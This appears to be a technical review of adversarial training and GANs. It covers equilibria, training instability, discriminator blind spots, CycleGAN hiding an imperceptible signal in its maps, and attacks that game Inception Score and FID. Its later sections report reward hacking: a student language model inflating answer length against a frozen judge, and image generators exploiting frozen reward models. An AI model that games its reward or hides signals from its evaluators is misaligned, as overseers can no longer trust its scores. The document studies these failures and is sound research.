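Without an attack, either rule is wrong on a quarter of the data. Under attack, either is wrong on all of it, because the negatives move to where the rule outputs "positive" and the positives move to 0. If the classifier instead tosses a coin to choose between A and B, only one of the rules misclassifies a negative that moves to one side, and the error falls to 3/4. But if the attacker always moves negatives to the right, the classifier can always use rule A and reduce the error to 1/2. The attacker therefore has to toss a coin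 as well. The error is then 3/4 and neither player can improve on it, so this is a mixed Nash equilibrium, in which the players randomise.

Meunier and colleagues prove more generally that the order of moves does not affect the value of the game if both players may randomise and the loss is bounded and satisfies a mild continuity condition. Under these conditions, approximate equilibria exist to any desired accuracy. An exact equilibrium exists if some mixture of classifiers attains the lowest possible worst-case loss, which is guaranteed when there are finitely many classifiers. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) uses this by listing known attacks and defences and solving the resulting finite game with linear programming.

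The example needs coins only because the classifier has so few rules. A third rule that answers "negative" everywhere would be wrong on exactly half the data under any attack. No rule can guarantee a lower error rate, because the attacker can move every positive to 0, where the negatives already are. The third rule and this attack form an equilibrium without randomisation. Pydi and Jog prove in their 2022 paper that such an equilibrium always exists for two classes in ordinary Euclidean space if the classifier can use any decision regions. In this example, the equilibrium also resembles the end of an ideal GAN game, since the classes coincide and the judge can only guess.

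Real classifiers can learn more than two rules but not every possible rule, so randomising could help them. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, Meunier and colleagues found that mixtures of networks beat a single adversarially trained network by more than 1% under attack, with no loss of accuracy on unperturbed images. Training two networks took about four times as long as ordinary adversarial training, and training four took about twelve times as long. They caution that the computation required made it difficult to draw precise conclusions.

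### GANs without an equilibrium

A GAN has an equilibrium if its generator can reproduce the data exactly. When that generator is paired with a discriminator that gives every input the same score, neither can gain by changing. In *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) examined what happens when the generator cannot reproduce the data exactly. They argue that this occurs in practice because common forms of regularisation restrict the generator.

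Their main counterexample has Gaussian data and a linear generator that can't spread its output as widely as the data. One dimension is enough to see the problem. Let the data have mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and let the generator produce Gaussians with any mean but a standard deviation of at most 1. Suppose it chooses mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The ideal discriminator's logit is the logarithm of the density ratio,

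$$s(x) = 0.375\,x^2 - 0.69 ,$$

which gives a score of 1/3 at the centre and 0.94 at $x = 3$. With the discriminator fixed, the generator gains by shifting all its output to one side, and the further it shifts the more it gains. The discriminator then responds, but the data are still wider than the output, so the new score again rises far from the centre and the generator can gain by moving far enough out. No pair of strategies is stable. The high scores at a distance are correct as density ratios, because the few points found there are nearly all real, but a generator that follows them leaves most of the data behind.

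Farnia and Ozdaglar prove that the original GAN has no equilibrium in this setting, and they prove the same for two kinds of Wasserstein GAN under somewhat different conditions. Even with a limited generator, both Wasserstein versions have an equilibrium if the data are narrower than anything the generator can produce.

They also tested three standard GANs on MNIST and CelebA. After 200,000 generator updates, they froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000 updates. At an equilibrium, the generator's objective could not have fallen any further. It fell rapidly in all six experiments, and the generated images got worse.

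As an alternative to the Nash equilibrium, Farnia and Ozdaglar propose the proximal equilibrium, in which the discriminator may adjust to the generator's move but incurs a penalty that grows with the size of the adjustment. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) describes it as a range of solutions: a very high penalty gives the Nash equilibrium, and a very low one gives a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player leads and the other responds freely. For Wasserstein GANs, Farnia and Ozdaglar prove that the best generator is part of a proximal equilibrium. A GAN can therefore have a good solution without a Nash equilibrium, as long as the discriminator keeps responding.

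Adversarial training is also a game with a leader, and its guarantee does not depend on a Nash equilibrium either. If the worst-case loss is low enough, no attack within the budget succeeds, whatever the attacker knows. The equilibrium results mainly help determine whether the classifier could do better by randomising.

### Why GAN training can go in circles

Even when an equilibrium exists, training may not reach it. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, show this with the Dirac-GAN, which has only two parameters. All the real data are at 0. The generator outputs $\theta$ for every noise input, and the discriminator's logit at $x$ is $\psi x$. The only equilibrium is $\theta = \psi = 0$.

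If a high logit means "real" and both players update at once with step size $h$, the updates near the equilibrium are

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \tfrac{h}{2}\,\psi, \qquad \psi \leftarrow \psi - \tfrac{h}{2}\,\theta .$$

The factor of 1/2 is the probability that corresponds to a logit of zero. Squaring and adding the two new values makes the cross terms cancel:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}^2 + \psi_{\text{new}}^2 = \Big(1 + \tfrac{h^2}{4}\Big)\big(\theta^2 + \psi^2\big).$$

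Each step therefore multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by $\sqrt{1 + h^2/4}$, the absolute value of the update's eigenvalues $1 \pm ih/2$. At $h = 0.1$ this factor is about 1.00125. The players take about 126 steps to circle the equilibrium once and end up 17% further away. A smaller step slows the spiral, but Mescheder and colleagues prove that the distance grows for every step size and every starting point.

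Suppose the generator starts at $\theta = 1$ with a flat discriminator. The discriminator learns to give lower scores to points further right, which pushes the generator left towards the data. The discriminator's slope keeps getting steeper until the generator reaches 0, so the push is strongest when it should be zero, and the generator overshoots. The same thing then happens from the other side.

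GAN training usually alternates between updating the two players. The eigenvalues then have size exactly 1 at ordinary step sizes, and in experiments the players cycle at a steady distance from the equilibrium. In the limit of infinitely small steps, they follow a circle. With the replacement loss, which trains the generator to raise $\log D$, they converge in this limit, but extremely slowly.

The two-parameter example is much simpler than a real GAN, but it shares an important feature with image data. Mescheder and colleagues trace the problem to data concentrated in a region with fewer dimensions than the input space, as natural images may be. Outside that region, there are no real data to flatten the discriminator's slope. Nagarajan and Kolter had earlier proved that, for data spread over the whole space, training converges if it starts close enough to equilibrium and takes small enough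 steps. But the steps may have to be impractically small if the data lie close to a lower-dimensional region. *The Numerics of GANs* (Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger, 2017) had already linked poor convergence to the kind of eigenvalues that cause rotation.

More recent losses still have this problem. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) repeats the analysis for a loss that compares generated items with real ones, and finds the same circling unless a gradient penalty damps it. *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) damps the circling with a penalty that ties the generator to a running average of its past weights.

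*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) attributes the cycling to losses that are non-convex in both players' parameters, but that can't be the whole explanation. The players still cycle when the Dirac-GAN uses the plain score as its objective instead of the logarithm, even though this objective is linear in each parameter separately.

### How adversarial training fails

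A similar example for adversarial training doesn't circle. Put the positives at 1 and the negatives at $-1$, use the same logit $\psi x$, and allow a budget $\epsilon$ below 1. For positive $\psi$, the attack moves every point towards 0 by $\epsilon$, and the loss becomes

$$\log\big(1 + e^{-\psi(1-\epsilon)}\big),$$

which falls steadily as $\psi$ grows. The attacker's position depends only on the current $\psi$, so there is no second parameter to lag behind and cause an overshoot.

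This assumes that the attack finds the worst point, but FGSM takes only one step and often misses it. Training on FGSM examples can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under FGSM stays high or even jumps while accuracy under PGD falls to almost zero, sometimes within one pass through the training data. This can happen because FGSM tests only one point in the allowed region around each image. The network can learn a curved loss that is low at that point and high elsewhere, and training on FGSM examples does not correct this. Unlike in the Dirac-GAN, the problem is that the attack is too weak, and a stronger attack such as PGD usually prevents it.

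Robust overfitting occurs even with PGD. Accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images, but on new images it peaks and then declines. This has more to do with limited data than with the game, since the classifier keeps improving on the objective for its training images. A common remedy is to stop training early. Meunier and colleagues, for example, kept the version of their model that was most robust to PGD during training, and report that adding networks to the mixture seemed to reduce the overfitting.

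Running a strong attack on held-out images reveals both failures, because it measures the accuracy under attack that adversarial training is meant to improve. The GAN objective is much less informative. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the discriminator's loss may reveal little about how good the images look. For instance, a perfect generator achieves a value of $-\log 4$ against the best discriminator, but a discriminator that outputs 1/2 for everything gives the same value with any generator.

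## Does a generator produce adversarial examples of its own discriminator?

A discriminator makes an error when it accepts a generated image as real, but the image may simply be realistic. If GAN training succeeds completely, the generator's images match the real data and the discriminator can only guess. The worry from 2014 was about a different kind of error, in which the discriminator's score rises although the image looks no better to a person. Because the score alone can't distinguish these errors, researchers have looked for nearly identical images that the discriminator classifies differently, one as real and the other as generated, and for signals in generated images that people can't see.

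### Near twins with opposite verdicts

Li, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *A New Perspective on Stabilizing GANs training*, define an adversarial example that a generator could make by itself. They start from a generated image $G(z)$ that the discriminator labels fake. The image has an adversarial example if another noise vector $\hat z$ yields an image that the discriminator labels real, and the two images are almost the same:

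$$D(G(z)) = F, \qquad D(G(\hat z)) = R, \qquad \|G(\hat z) - G(z)\|_p \le \delta .$$

$F$ and $R$ are the discriminator's target outputs for fake and real images. Both images come from the generator, so nobody has altered any pixels directly.

Li and colleagues measured the proportion of generated CIFAR-10 images that have such a twin, using $\delta = 0.1$. They describe the proportion as large and unstable for several GAN models. It was low and stable when they trained the discriminator on attacked images, an approach related to *Rob GAN* (Liu, 2019).

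How similar the twins look depends on the norm, which the definition doesn't specify. If pixel values run from $-1$ to 1, as they often do in GANs, a max-norm limit of 0.1 lets every value change by up to about 13 levels on the 0–255 brightness scale. A Euclidean limit of 0.1, spread evenly over 3,072 values, changes each by only about a quarter of a level. It would be much more surprising if the discriminator classified the twins differently in the second case.

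Li and colleagues infer that generators unintentionally produce adversarial examples during training, and that these add noise to the generator's gradient and may be part of the reason GAN training is unstable. But the discriminator's classification can flip when its score has hardly changed. Near equilibrium, the discriminator outputs about 1/2 everywhere. If the threshold is also 1/2, a change from 0.49 to 0.51 flips the classification, although the logit rises by only 0.08. A change from 0.05 to 0.95 raises the logit by 5.9. Over a distance of 0.1, the first change requires an average logit slope of 0.8 and the second a slope of 59. A count of flips includes both changes equally, although only the second looks like a blind spot.

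The definition literally requires the scores to reach $F$ and $R$, which would exclude the smaller change. But a continuous score almost never equals its target exactly, so any count needs a threshold. The drop after hardening doesn't settle the question either, because a flatter discriminator should produce fewer flips of both kinds.

This objection matters more the closer real GANs come to equilibrium. The GANs that Farnia and Ozdaglar tested had not reached it after 200,000 updates. Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, found that the discriminator's loss approached zero in BigGAN, their large image generator, whereas a discriminator that outputs 1/2 everywhere has a substantial loss. Li and colleagues counted twins in different models, but these results make it less likely that small changes around 1/2 explain all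 the flips. Reporting the difference in score between the twins would be more informative than a count.

### Attacking the discriminator directly

Li and colleagues also ran PGD on the pixels of generated and real images. The discriminator came from DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, trained on MNIST. They recorded the average number of steps before an attack succeeded:

| Discriminator | Generated digits | Real digits |
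|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.2 | 3.88 |
| Trained on attacked images | 37.36 | 7.44 |

In Li and colleagues' figures, the attack needed almost twelve times as many steps against the hardened discriminator on generated digits and about twice as many on real ones. They write that the hardened discriminator "significantly reduced" the number of steps, but this is probably a slip, since a more resistant discriminator should increase it. They give no step size with these figures, so the number of steps doesn't show how far the images moved.

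The objection about equilibrium is weaker here because the generated digits came from a generator that had not converged. An ordinary discriminator should have been able to reject them easily, but about three steps were enough to change its answer. Li and colleagues report that they could not tell the altered images from the originals by eye. This is good evidence that discriminators misclassify some images close to those they train on.

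The pixel attack is weaker evidence that a generator finds adversarial examples, because a generator can't change pixels one by one. Li and colleagues use the attack to approximate a search over noise vectors, which would take too much computation during training. They argue that a generator is likely to produce adversarial examples, but they assume that it has unlimited capacity and no "prior", meaning no built-in bias toward some images over others. Real generators have limited capacity and usually a strong prior.

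### CycleGAN's hidden signal

A generator can nevertheless learn to produce faint patterns that another network reads and people don't see. The clearest case is CycleGAN, a system that learns to translate between two kinds of image without matched pairs. One network, $F$, turns aerial photographs into maps, and another, $G$, turns maps into aerial photographs. Each kind of output has its own discriminator. The loss also includes a cycle consistency term,

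$$\|G(F(x)) - x\| + \|F(G(y)) - y\| ,$$

which is small when a photograph $x$ or a map $y$ comes back unchanged from a round trip.

In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained a CycleGAN on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps. They then used it to convert a photograph from outside the training set into a map and back. The reconstructed photograph was nearly identical to the original, including a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the same area of the map looked solid grey.

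A map leaves out details such as the colour of roofs and the position of trees, so the visible map isn't enough to recover the photograph. When Chu and colleagues amplified the local contrast of the generated maps, they found a fine pattern in areas that had looked empty.

To locate the information, they added noise to the maps and measured how much the reconstructed photographs changed, averaging over 50 photographs. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3/256, about three brightness levels, already had nearly the maximum effect. JPEG compression of the map also destroyed the reconstruction, but noise that varied smoothly across neighbouring pixels did little damage. Most of the information must therefore be in the faint, fine-grained pattern rather than in the visible map.

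Chu and colleagues also edited a tree into a photograph at two places and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, $G$ produced a photograph with both trees. $G$ therefore responds almost linearly to signals this small, as classifiers do under the linear explanation of adversarial examples. Adding one of the changes to an entirely different map did not reliably produce a tree, so the signal depends on the image around it.

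They then ran a standard adversarial attack on $G$. Starting from an arbitrary map, they used gradient descent on its pixels to minimise $\|G(y) - x^*\|$, where $x^*$ was an aerial photograph of their choice. The resulting map looked the same as the original, but $G$ turned it into the chosen photograph. The cycle consistency term has almost the same form, but training minimises it over the weights of both translators. Chu and colleagues therefore describe CycleGAN's training as a continual attack on $G$, in which $F$ learns to generate adversarial examples.

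This shows that one set of shared weights can produce a different imperceptible signal for each image. However, $F$ receives a whole photograph, while an ordinary generator receives a short list of random numbers. $F$ also targets the second translator, $G$, rather than a discriminator, and $G$ is not an opponent. Training changes the weights of $G$ to lower the same loss, which makes $G$ more sensitive to the signal. Chu and colleagues found that the perturbation needed for a convincing attack shrank as training went on. Training pushes a discriminator the other way, because it sees the generator's images labeled "fake".

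Real maps don't contain the signal, so a good enough discriminator for maps could have used it to reject the generated ones. The signal was still there after 500 passes through the training data. Either the discriminator didn't detect it, or the signal improved the cycle consistency term enough to outweigh a lower score from the discriminator.

Chu and colleagues suggest adding a fourth channel to the map, so that $F$ can store the missing information there instead of hiding it in the image. They also warn that the problem could affect any loss that passes one network's output through another, and they name GANs as an example.

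### Why GAN images are still recognisable

GANs usually don't generate meaningless images with high scores, even if their discriminators have blind spots and their generators can produce faint patterns. The simplest explanation is that the discriminator keeps training. A meaningless pattern raises the score only until the discriminator learns to reject images that contain it. A change that makes the images more like real ones lasts longer, because the discriminator can't penalise it without also lowering the scores of real images. Over many rounds, the effects of the meaningless patterns should largely cancel, while the real improvements accumulate.

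Some support for this comes from BigGAN's training collapses, in which image quality dropped from its best to its worst within a few hundred iterations. Brock and colleagues resumed training from ten or twenty thousand iterations before a collapse, with one setting changed. The model collapsed immediately when they lowered the discriminator's learning rate or froze the discriminator. Lowering the generator's learning rate could delay the collapse by more than 100,000 iterations, although the images then stopped improving or slowly got worse.

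The discriminator therefore has to keep up with the generator, as Goodfellow and colleagues warned in 2014. They called mode collapse "the Helvetica scenario". But keeping up may not be enough to prevent collapse. In BigGAN, extra discriminator steps either made no difference or delayed the collapse but hindered further progress. A collapse also doesn't prove that the generator has found adversarial patterns, since training can break down in other ways.

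Continued training is an incomplete explanation for another reason. In the FGSM paper's experiments, a classifier that had learned to reject noise images still accepted noise images with a gradient step added. If each new discriminator has new blind spots, something other than continued training must make them hard for the generator to reach.

The generator's architecture may make it less likely to produce adversarial noise. Convolutional generators build an image from coarse to fine and apply the same small filters at every position. This makes smooth areas, edges and repeated textures easier to produce than an unrelated value at every pixel, a bias known as the deep image prior. For example, the last layer of a BigGAN with 64 base channels uses $3 \times 3 \times 64 \times 3 = 1{,}728$ filter weights to produce all 49,152 values of a 128 by 128 pixel image. An FGSM attack on the same image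 sets the sign of the change to each value separately.

The size of the noise vector also restricts the generator. BigGAN uses 128 random numbers per image by default, but Brock and colleagues could train it successfully with as few as 8, and with 32 the results were only slightly worse. With 8 numbers, small changes to the noise can move an image in at most 8 independent directions, which limits the generator's ability to produce nearly identical images that differ only in meaningless detail. A change to the generator's weights could still add such detail to every image at once.

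The evidence is mixed on whether a generator's architecture keeps it from producing adversarial examples. Convolution isn't essential, at least for simple images, because Goodfellow and colleagues produced recognisable digits in 2014 with multilayer perceptrons, which have no convolutions. It also isn't a reliable safeguard, because CycleGAN's translators are convolutional and still learned to produce fine patterns. An architectural bias toward natural structure probably makes meaningless patterns less likely when training doesn't specifically reward them, but a strong enough reward can overcome it.

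A smoother discriminator should help too, since a faint pattern can't raise the score much if the slope is small. BigGAN uses spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can amplify its input. Brock and colleagues also tried adding $R_1$, a penalty on large input gradients on real images. With a strength of 10, training became stable, but the Inception Score fell by 45%. With a strength of 1, the lowest that prevented sudden collapse in their main experiments, it fell by 20%. They got better images by leaving the penalty out and stopping training before the collapse.

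Smoothing BigGAN's discriminator lowered the score, which is some evidence that blind spots weren't the main obstacle to better images. The evidence is limited because the penalty doesn't distinguish meaningless patterns from useful details. It may have removed some blind spots but still done more harm than good by making the discriminator less sensitive to real differences.

### What a memorising discriminator can teach

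These explanations all assume that the discriminator has learned something about what real images look like. But BigGAN's discriminators seem to have learned little that applies to new photographs. Brock and colleagues tested them on real images from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The discriminators classified more than 98% of the training images as real, but only 50–55% of images they had not seen. The result was the same with every kind of regularisation. Brock and colleagues conclude that the discriminators had memorised the training set. They don't consider this a fault, because they think a discriminator's purpose is to give the generator a useful signal, not to generalise.

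This supports one part of the 2014 worry, since a score that fails on about half of all new photographs is not a general measure of realism. But BigGAN's images were in one respect the reverse of adversarial examples. A loss near zero means that the discriminator was rejecting nearly all of them at a stage when many looked convincing to people.

The result puzzled participants in a LessWrong forum thread, *GAN Discriminators Don't Generalize?*. The person who started it asked why the figure for new photographs was not close to zero. A discriminator that accepted only the images it had memorised would reject every new photograph and score 0%. Someone replied that random guessing would give 50%, but a discriminator doesn't have to guess at random. The test contained only real images, so a discriminator that always answered "real" would have scored 100%.

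The original poster came to think that the discriminator's answers are nonsensical away from the training images and the generator's output. This fits the theory of the ideal discriminator, which doesn't specify the score where there are neither real nor generated data. New photographs belong to the real data in principle, but the discriminator was trained on only a finite set of photographs.

It is harder to explain what the generator learns from such a discriminator. If the discriminator accepts only training images, the generator can most reliably raise its score by copying them. Brock and colleagues searched the training set for the images closest to their generated ones, measured both by pixels and by the features of pretrained classifiers, and the closest matches were visibly different. Gradually changing the noise vector from one sample's to another's also produced convincing images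 along the way. Both results are evidence against simple copying.

A commenter in the thread offered what they admitted was a hand-waving explanation. The discriminator might learn a fuzzy region around each real image. As the generator moves towards the image, the discriminator pushes it back from this region, which shrinks as training continues. The generator therefore stays among the real images without reaching any of them. Since neural networks tend to learn simple functions, it learns a general model of the images, even though copying them would have been the best strategy.

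The original poster instead suggested that the generator might succeed by exploiting patterns in how the discriminator compresses the training images, and that the discriminator then changes those patterns. The discriminator can store only a compressed version of the images because it has far fewer parameters than the training set has bytes. The generated images would look good because the simplest patterns are also the ones that human vision and measures such as FID respond to. If so, the generator does exploit the discriminator's weaknesses, but mostly those that involve visible features. The commenter objected that every generative model compresses its data, so compression explains little. The poster answered that the suggestion was about compression in the discriminator. Neither side had an experiment to test its explanation.

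Results on a larger dataset are weak evidence that memorisation contributes to training collapse. Brock and colleagues also trained BigGAN on 292 million images from JFT-300M, and training remained stable for hundreds of thousands of iterations. The commenter calculated that 500,000 iterations with 2,048 images each would go through that dataset only about 3.4 times, which makes memorisation unlikely. A typical ImageNet run collapsed after 200,000 iterations, having gone through the roughly 1.3 million training images more than 300 times.

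That pattern would make sense if memorisation contributes to collapse. But on ImageNet, Brock and colleagues also tried a smaller discriminator and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Both should make memorisation harder, but they made the results worse. A useful test would be to show a JFT-300M discriminator new photographs from the same collection, which the commenter doubted anyone had done. If it classified them as real, it would have learned something general about photographs that the generator could learn too. If it still rejected about half of them, memorisation of individual images would no longer be a convincing reason.

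## What happens when the network that judges the generator stops learning?

A discriminator that has memorised its training photographs can still train a good generator, as long as it keeps learning. If its weights stop changing while the generator continues to update, the generator maximises a fixed score, as an attacker does, but without a perturbation budget. Once it finds a bad image that scores highly, nothing lowers that score, so the generator can keep producing the image. The same applies to any frozen judge, including a classifier or a reward model, which is a network trained to predict how good people would find an output.

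A frozen judge can be accurate on almost every picture and still fail in this way. Suppose good and bad pictures differ by 2 points, and the judge scores one picture in a thousand 5 points too high and the rest correctly. Its average error is only 0.005 points, but a generator that maximises the score will end up producing the overrated pictures.

### Unrecognisable images with near-certain labels

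In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) ran this kind of search against two trained classifiers, LeNet for MNIST digits and AlexNet for ImageNet photographs. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which needs the classifier's probabilities but not its gradient. The algorithm stores the best image so far for every class. In each round it copies a stored image, changes the copy at random, and keeps it for any class in which it has a higher probability than the current best.

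In one representation of the images, every pixel starts as random noise and changes independently. In the other, a small network computes each pixel's colour from its coordinates, which tends to produce symmetrical and repeated patterns.

| Classifier | Image made from | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Separate pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet | Pattern network | 200 | 99.99% |
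| AlexNet | Separate pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet | Pattern network | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The digit images did not look like digits, and a person would not have been able to name the ImageNet classes without the labels. Even when the search varied each pixel separately, it found images for 45 ImageNet classes that AlexNet labelled with at least 99% confidence. A third method, gradient ascent on the pixels, reached 99.99% confidence with images that were also mostly unrecognisable.

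The pattern network could produce better pictures. Visitors to a website called PicBreeder had used the same kind of network to evolve images by choosing the ones they liked, and many of the results were recognisable objects. AlexNet's labels for these often matched the names people had given them. So the main difference was whether people or a frozen classifier selected the images.

Many of the evolved images contained features of their class. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the search needs to produce only the features that distinguish a class from the others, because a classifier divides up the whole space of possible images and may assign a class far more of that space than real examples occupy. A model that also estimated how likely an image is to occur could discount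 such images.

### Steering a diffusion model with a classifier

A diffusion model guided by a classifier combines both kinds of estimate. The model generates an image by starting from noise and removing a little at each of many steps. At each step, a network $\epsilon_\theta(z, c)$ estimates the noise in the current image $z$, given the class $c$ that the image should show. This estimate is approximately $-\sigma \nabla_z \log p(z \mid c)$, where $\sigma$ is the noise level, so removing the noise moves the image towards more likely images of the class.

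Classifier guidance, which Dhariwal and Nichol introduced in 2021, adds the input gradient of a separately trained classifier:

$$\tilde\epsilon(z,c) = \epsilon_\theta(z,c) - w\,\sigma\,\nabla_z \log p(c \mid z).$$

The weight $w$ sets the guidance strength. Since the sampler subtracts the estimated noise, the extra term moves the image up the classifier's gradient. The sampled images approximately follow a distribution proportional to $p(z \mid c)\,p(c \mid z)^w$. If two images are equally likely under the diffusion model and the classifier gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the first becomes 3 times as likely as the second at $w = 1$ and 81 times as likely at $w = 4$.

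Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, remarked that classifier guidance can be seen as a gradient-based adversarial attack on the classifier. They asked whether guidance improves FID and Inception Score simply because it is adversarial against classifiers, since both metrics are computed with a classifier. They also noted that it resembles GAN training, particularly when the generator has no weights of its own.

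Classifier guidance is probably less of an attack than the formula suggests, for two reasons. First, the diffusion model's own term pulls the image back towards likely images, which an evolutionary search does not do. Second, the guiding classifier has to work on noisy images, so it is usually a different network from the one that computes the scores, and an exploit would have to transfer between them. Fooling images transfer only partly. AlexNet gave the same label as GoogLeNet to 20.7% of the images that Nguyen and colleagues evolved against GoogLeNet.

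Ho and Salimans tested the suspicion by removing the classifier. They trained one network to estimate the noise both with and without the class label, and then exaggerated the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon(z,c) = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z,c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z).$$

*Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* varied the guidance weight $w$ and obtained a trade-off between FID and Inception Score similar to that of classifier guidance. The improvement therefore doesn't require a classifier's gradient, so an adversarial effect isn't needed to explain it. The gains from classifier guidance could still be partly adversarial.

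*NatADiff* (2025) uses classifier guidance as a deliberate attack, to produce natural-looking images that classifiers get wrong. In batches of 50 images with guidance strengths from 20 to 200, the attack's success rate rose with the strength. The paper concludes that the attack and ordinary guidance work by the same mechanism. (Robust classifiers make better guides than ordinary ones, according to both *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) and *GradCheck* (2024).)

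### Exploiting Inception Score and FID

The two standard measures of generated images are themselves frozen judges, because both use a pretrained Inception classifier whose weights never change. The Inception Score is

$$\text{IS} = \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{KL}\big(p(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\big]\Big),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $p(y \mid x)$ is the classifier's prediction for one image and $p(y)$ is its average prediction over all of them. The score is high when the classifier is confident about each image and the predicted classes vary. With 1,000 classes, it can range from 1 to 1,000.

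In *A Note on the Inception Score*, Barratt and Sharma (2018) came close to the maximum Inception Score using noise. They assigned random images to the classes in turn and applied 100 sign-gradient steps of size 0.001 towards the assigned class, a repeated form of FGSM. The resulting images scored 986.10, while real ImageNet photographs scored between 63 and 66 in their tests. When they started from the output of a Wasserstein GAN trained on CIFAR-10, the same steps raised the score to about 900 without making the images look any more natural.

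FID treats the Inception network's features for the real and the generated images as two Gaussians and measures the distance between them:

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_R - \mu_G\|^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_R + \Sigma_G - 2(\Sigma_R\Sigma_G)^{1/2}\big).$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the real ($R$) and generated ($G$) features. In *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022) used separate attacks on FID and the Inception Score to make each score better or worse. To make FID worse, they used 100 steps of PGD to move each real photograph's features as far as possible from their original values, while changing no pixel value by more than 0.01. To make FID better, they started from noise and matched its features to those of a real photograph.

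| ImageNet-sized images | Inception Score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 250.74 | 0 |
| Photographs with imperceptible changes | 2.88 | 7,929 |
| Optimised noise | 136.82 | 1.05 |

Inception Scores can safely be compared only within each paper, because the two papers' scores for real ImageNet photographs differ widely. At CIFAR-10 size, the optimised noise had an FID of 9.94, close to the 9.62 that Ansari and colleagues reached by refining GAN images with a discriminator.

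Alfarra and colleagues also attacked the latent vectors of StyleGANv2, a face generator. Latent vectors give an attacker much less freedom than pixels do, but FID still scored a set of faces with obvious artifacts better than a more natural-looking set. Replacing FID's Inception network with an adversarially trained version made the score harder to manipulate.

People who train generators rarely optimise the score directly, as these attacks do. They do use scores to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and Barratt and Sharma warn that this also selects for adversarial examples. But choosing among a few dozen trained models is a far weaker search than following the gradient for 100 steps, and Barratt and Sharma expect the effect on the field to matter only if the practice continues for a long time.

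Reinforcement learning applies much more pressure. *AdaNAT* (2024) and its successor *AdaGen* (2026) both use it for image generation. Both consider FID as the reward but reject it, partly because FID needs a large set of images, whereas training needs a score for each image. Both instead train a reward model alongside the generation policy, in the hope of "resisting overfitting", as *AdaNAT* puts it.

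### Frozen and retrained reward models

In reinforcement learning, the generator receives a score for each output but no input gradient. It finds exploits by trial and error, since training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises but the outputs don't improve.

Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, compared a frozen judge with a retrained one for text. They trained small language models, the students, to imitate GPT-5-Chat, the teacher, from its written answers alone. The judge reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number $D$. For a teacher's answer $y_t$ and a student's answer $y_s$, its loss is

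$$-\log \sigma\big(D(y_t) - D(y_s)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ converts the difference into a probability. The loss is small when the teacher's answer scores much higher. Text consists of discrete tokens, so the judge's gradient can't pass back into the student as it does in an image GAN. The student instead writes eight answers to each prompt, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely.

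For the frozen version, Chi and colleagues first trained a student on the teacher's answers for one pass through the data. They then kept the student fixed, trained the judge for two passes to tell the student's answers from the teacher's, and froze the judge. In the other version, they trained the student and judge together throughout.

With the frozen judge, reward hacking appeared after about 300 steps. The student's answers grew to up to 1,300 tokens, close to the limit of 1,536, while the teacher's averaged 329 on the main test set. With the retrained judge, Chi and colleagues saw no reward hacking over thousands of steps. The comparison is fairly clean because both judges had learned from the same teacher's answers. However, the main evidence of failure is answer length, which shows that the student trained with the frozen judge had departed from the teacher, but not how much worse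 its answers were.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, made a similar comparison for images. Their generator was Stable Diffusion 3, and the judge was PickScore, a reward model trained on people's choices between pictures. The version with a frozen judge was an existing method, Flow-GRPO. In the version with a retrained judge, the researchers monitored the average scores of generated pictures and of reference pictures from another generator, Qwen-Image. When the generated pictures scored higher, the researchers took this as a sign of possible reward hacking and trained the last two layers of PickScore's image network to tell the two sets apart.

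| | PickScore |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 before reinforcement learning | 21.70 |
| Frozen judge | 22.82 |
| Frozen judge, with a penalty for moving away from the original model | 21.84 |
| Retrained judge | 22.78 |

The frozen and retrained versions scored almost the same, but expert evaluators preferred the image quality of the retrained version in 70% of comparisons. Mao and colleagues do not report the step at which score and image quality began to diverge. The penalty in the third row works somewhat like a perturbation budget, and it removed most of the gain in score.

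The frozen judge wasn't trained on the reference pictures, so some of the improvement may come from those pictures and not from the repeated retraining. Training PickScore on them once and then freezing it would separate the two effects. A second experiment, in which the reward was how accurately a program could read text in the picture, doesn't separate them. That reward has nothing to retrain, so Mao and colleagues combined it with a measure of similarity to the references.

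### Does retraining remove the exploit or only move it?

Nguyen and colleagues had tried retraining in 2014. They added the fooling images to the training data as an extra class, trained a new classifier and searched again. After 15 rounds of this on MNIST, fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, but the search still found new ones that the classifier labelled with 99.99% confidence.

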